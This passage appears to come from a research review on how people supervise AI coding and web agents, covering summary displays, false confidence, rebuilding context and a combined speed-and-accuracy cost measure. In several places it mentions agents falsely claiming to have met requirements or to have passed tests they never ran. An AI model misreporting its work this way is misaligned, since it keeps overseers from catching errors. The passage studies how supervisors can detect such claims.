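The harm from the change in confidence could outweigh the benefit of the time saved. With the ordinary display, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and in everyday work that doubt might have prompted them to look again. With the redesigned display, they were about equally sure of both. The samples were small, though, and people could have found errors faster with the redesigned display by chance.

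The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to confirm, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Checking an agent's code may be harder than checking the work in these tasks. Participants could search the web themselves, and many redid the task, but a programmer can't easily redo an hour of an agent's work to compare the results.

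### Whether rebuilding context by hand is worth the effort

Some people who supervise coding agents think that a good summary can leave them understanding less. When Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot, which automatically summarizes each session, one participant described using it as "giving up my internal representation". Another reported "not thinking as hard". Two others said that working out what each agent was doing when they switched sessions without the tool reinforced their memory of it. A fifth noticed that they tended to keep moving forward and ask the agents fewer follow-up questions.

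The memory-for-goals model gives this view some support, since working out what a session is for brings its goal to mind again. So does the out-of-the-loop effect. A programmer who has traced where the rounding function is used may see at once that a later change will affect the export, while one who has only read that the fix is finished probably won't.

The main counterargument is that much of this effort is bookkeeping. Finding the right terminal window or scrolling past forty routine searches teaches a supervisor very little about the code. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only a quarter of the steps were needed to verify the answer. The paper's tool picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters, so people can check the evidence themselves. In a study with 14 people, the tool reduced time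 and effort on the tasks they completed correctly.

Long and colleagues similarly recommend a clear path from each coding agent's summary to the code, decisions and evidence behind it. The programmer could then click on "all invoice tests pass" to see the command and its output, or on "moved the rounding function" to see every place that uses it. If the agent never ran the tests, there would be no output to link to, and the missing link would warn the programmer.

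Neither side has strong evidence. The worry about lost understanding is based on interview comments from people who had used the tool for one 20-minute block. Their ratings of how much control they had over the agents didn't fall, and Long and colleagues didn't measure how well participants understood the code. The HANSEL result excludes tasks that people got wrong, so it can't show whether the evidence pages helped them avoid mistakes. The redesigned display in the browser-agent study also linked claims to evidence, but people caught no more errors with it. Links make checking easier, but people still have to decide to check, and a row of green ticks may discourage them from doing so.

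It makes sense to automate the bookkeeping and leave the supervisor some of the thinking. For example, software could open the right session and prompt the supervisor to say what else the change might affect before showing the agent's answer. This would take longer than reading a summary, so it is better suited to a change in how invoices are calculated than to a new column heading.

A fair test would check whether people can still intervene after relying on summaries. Two groups could supervise the same sessions for an hour, one with summaries and one without. Both would then correct a new fault using only the code and the log. If the group with summaries did worse, rebuilding context by hand would have had some value beyond the decisions made during the hour.

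### Scoring speed and correctness together

Studies of aids that help supervisors resume a task should record how long each person takes to make their first decision and whether that decision is right. Timing only correct decisions can exaggerate the benefit. In the third browser-agent study, people were 41 seconds faster with the redesigned display when they caught an error, but only 12 seconds faster across all judgements.

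One way to combine the two measures is to add the time that wrong decisions will cost later:

average cost = minutes to first decision + (share of decisions that are wrong × minutes to repair a wrong one)

The figures below are invented to show how this works:

| What the supervisor reads | Minutes to first decision | Wrong decisions | Cost if a repair takes 5 minutes | Cost if a repair takes 30 minutes |
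|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and changed code | 6 | 10% | 6.5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Summary alone | 2 | 30% | 3.5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Summary with links to evidence | 3.5 | 12% | 4.1 minutes | 7.1 minutes |

Reading only the summary is the best choice when mistakes are quick to fix and the worst when they aren't. In Yang and colleagues' study, dealing with a false or unsupported claim took an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, with a median of 5.6. Those figures don't include the time users spent reading and replying, so a supervisor could spend more or less time than that. For some mistakes, such as emailing wrong invoices to customers, time is a poor measure of the harm.

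Researchers should report errors on sound and faulty work separately, because approving faulty work usually does more damage than sending sound work back. If 95% of the work in a study were sound, a supervisor who approved everything without reading it would be right 95% of the time and finish in seconds, but would miss every fault.
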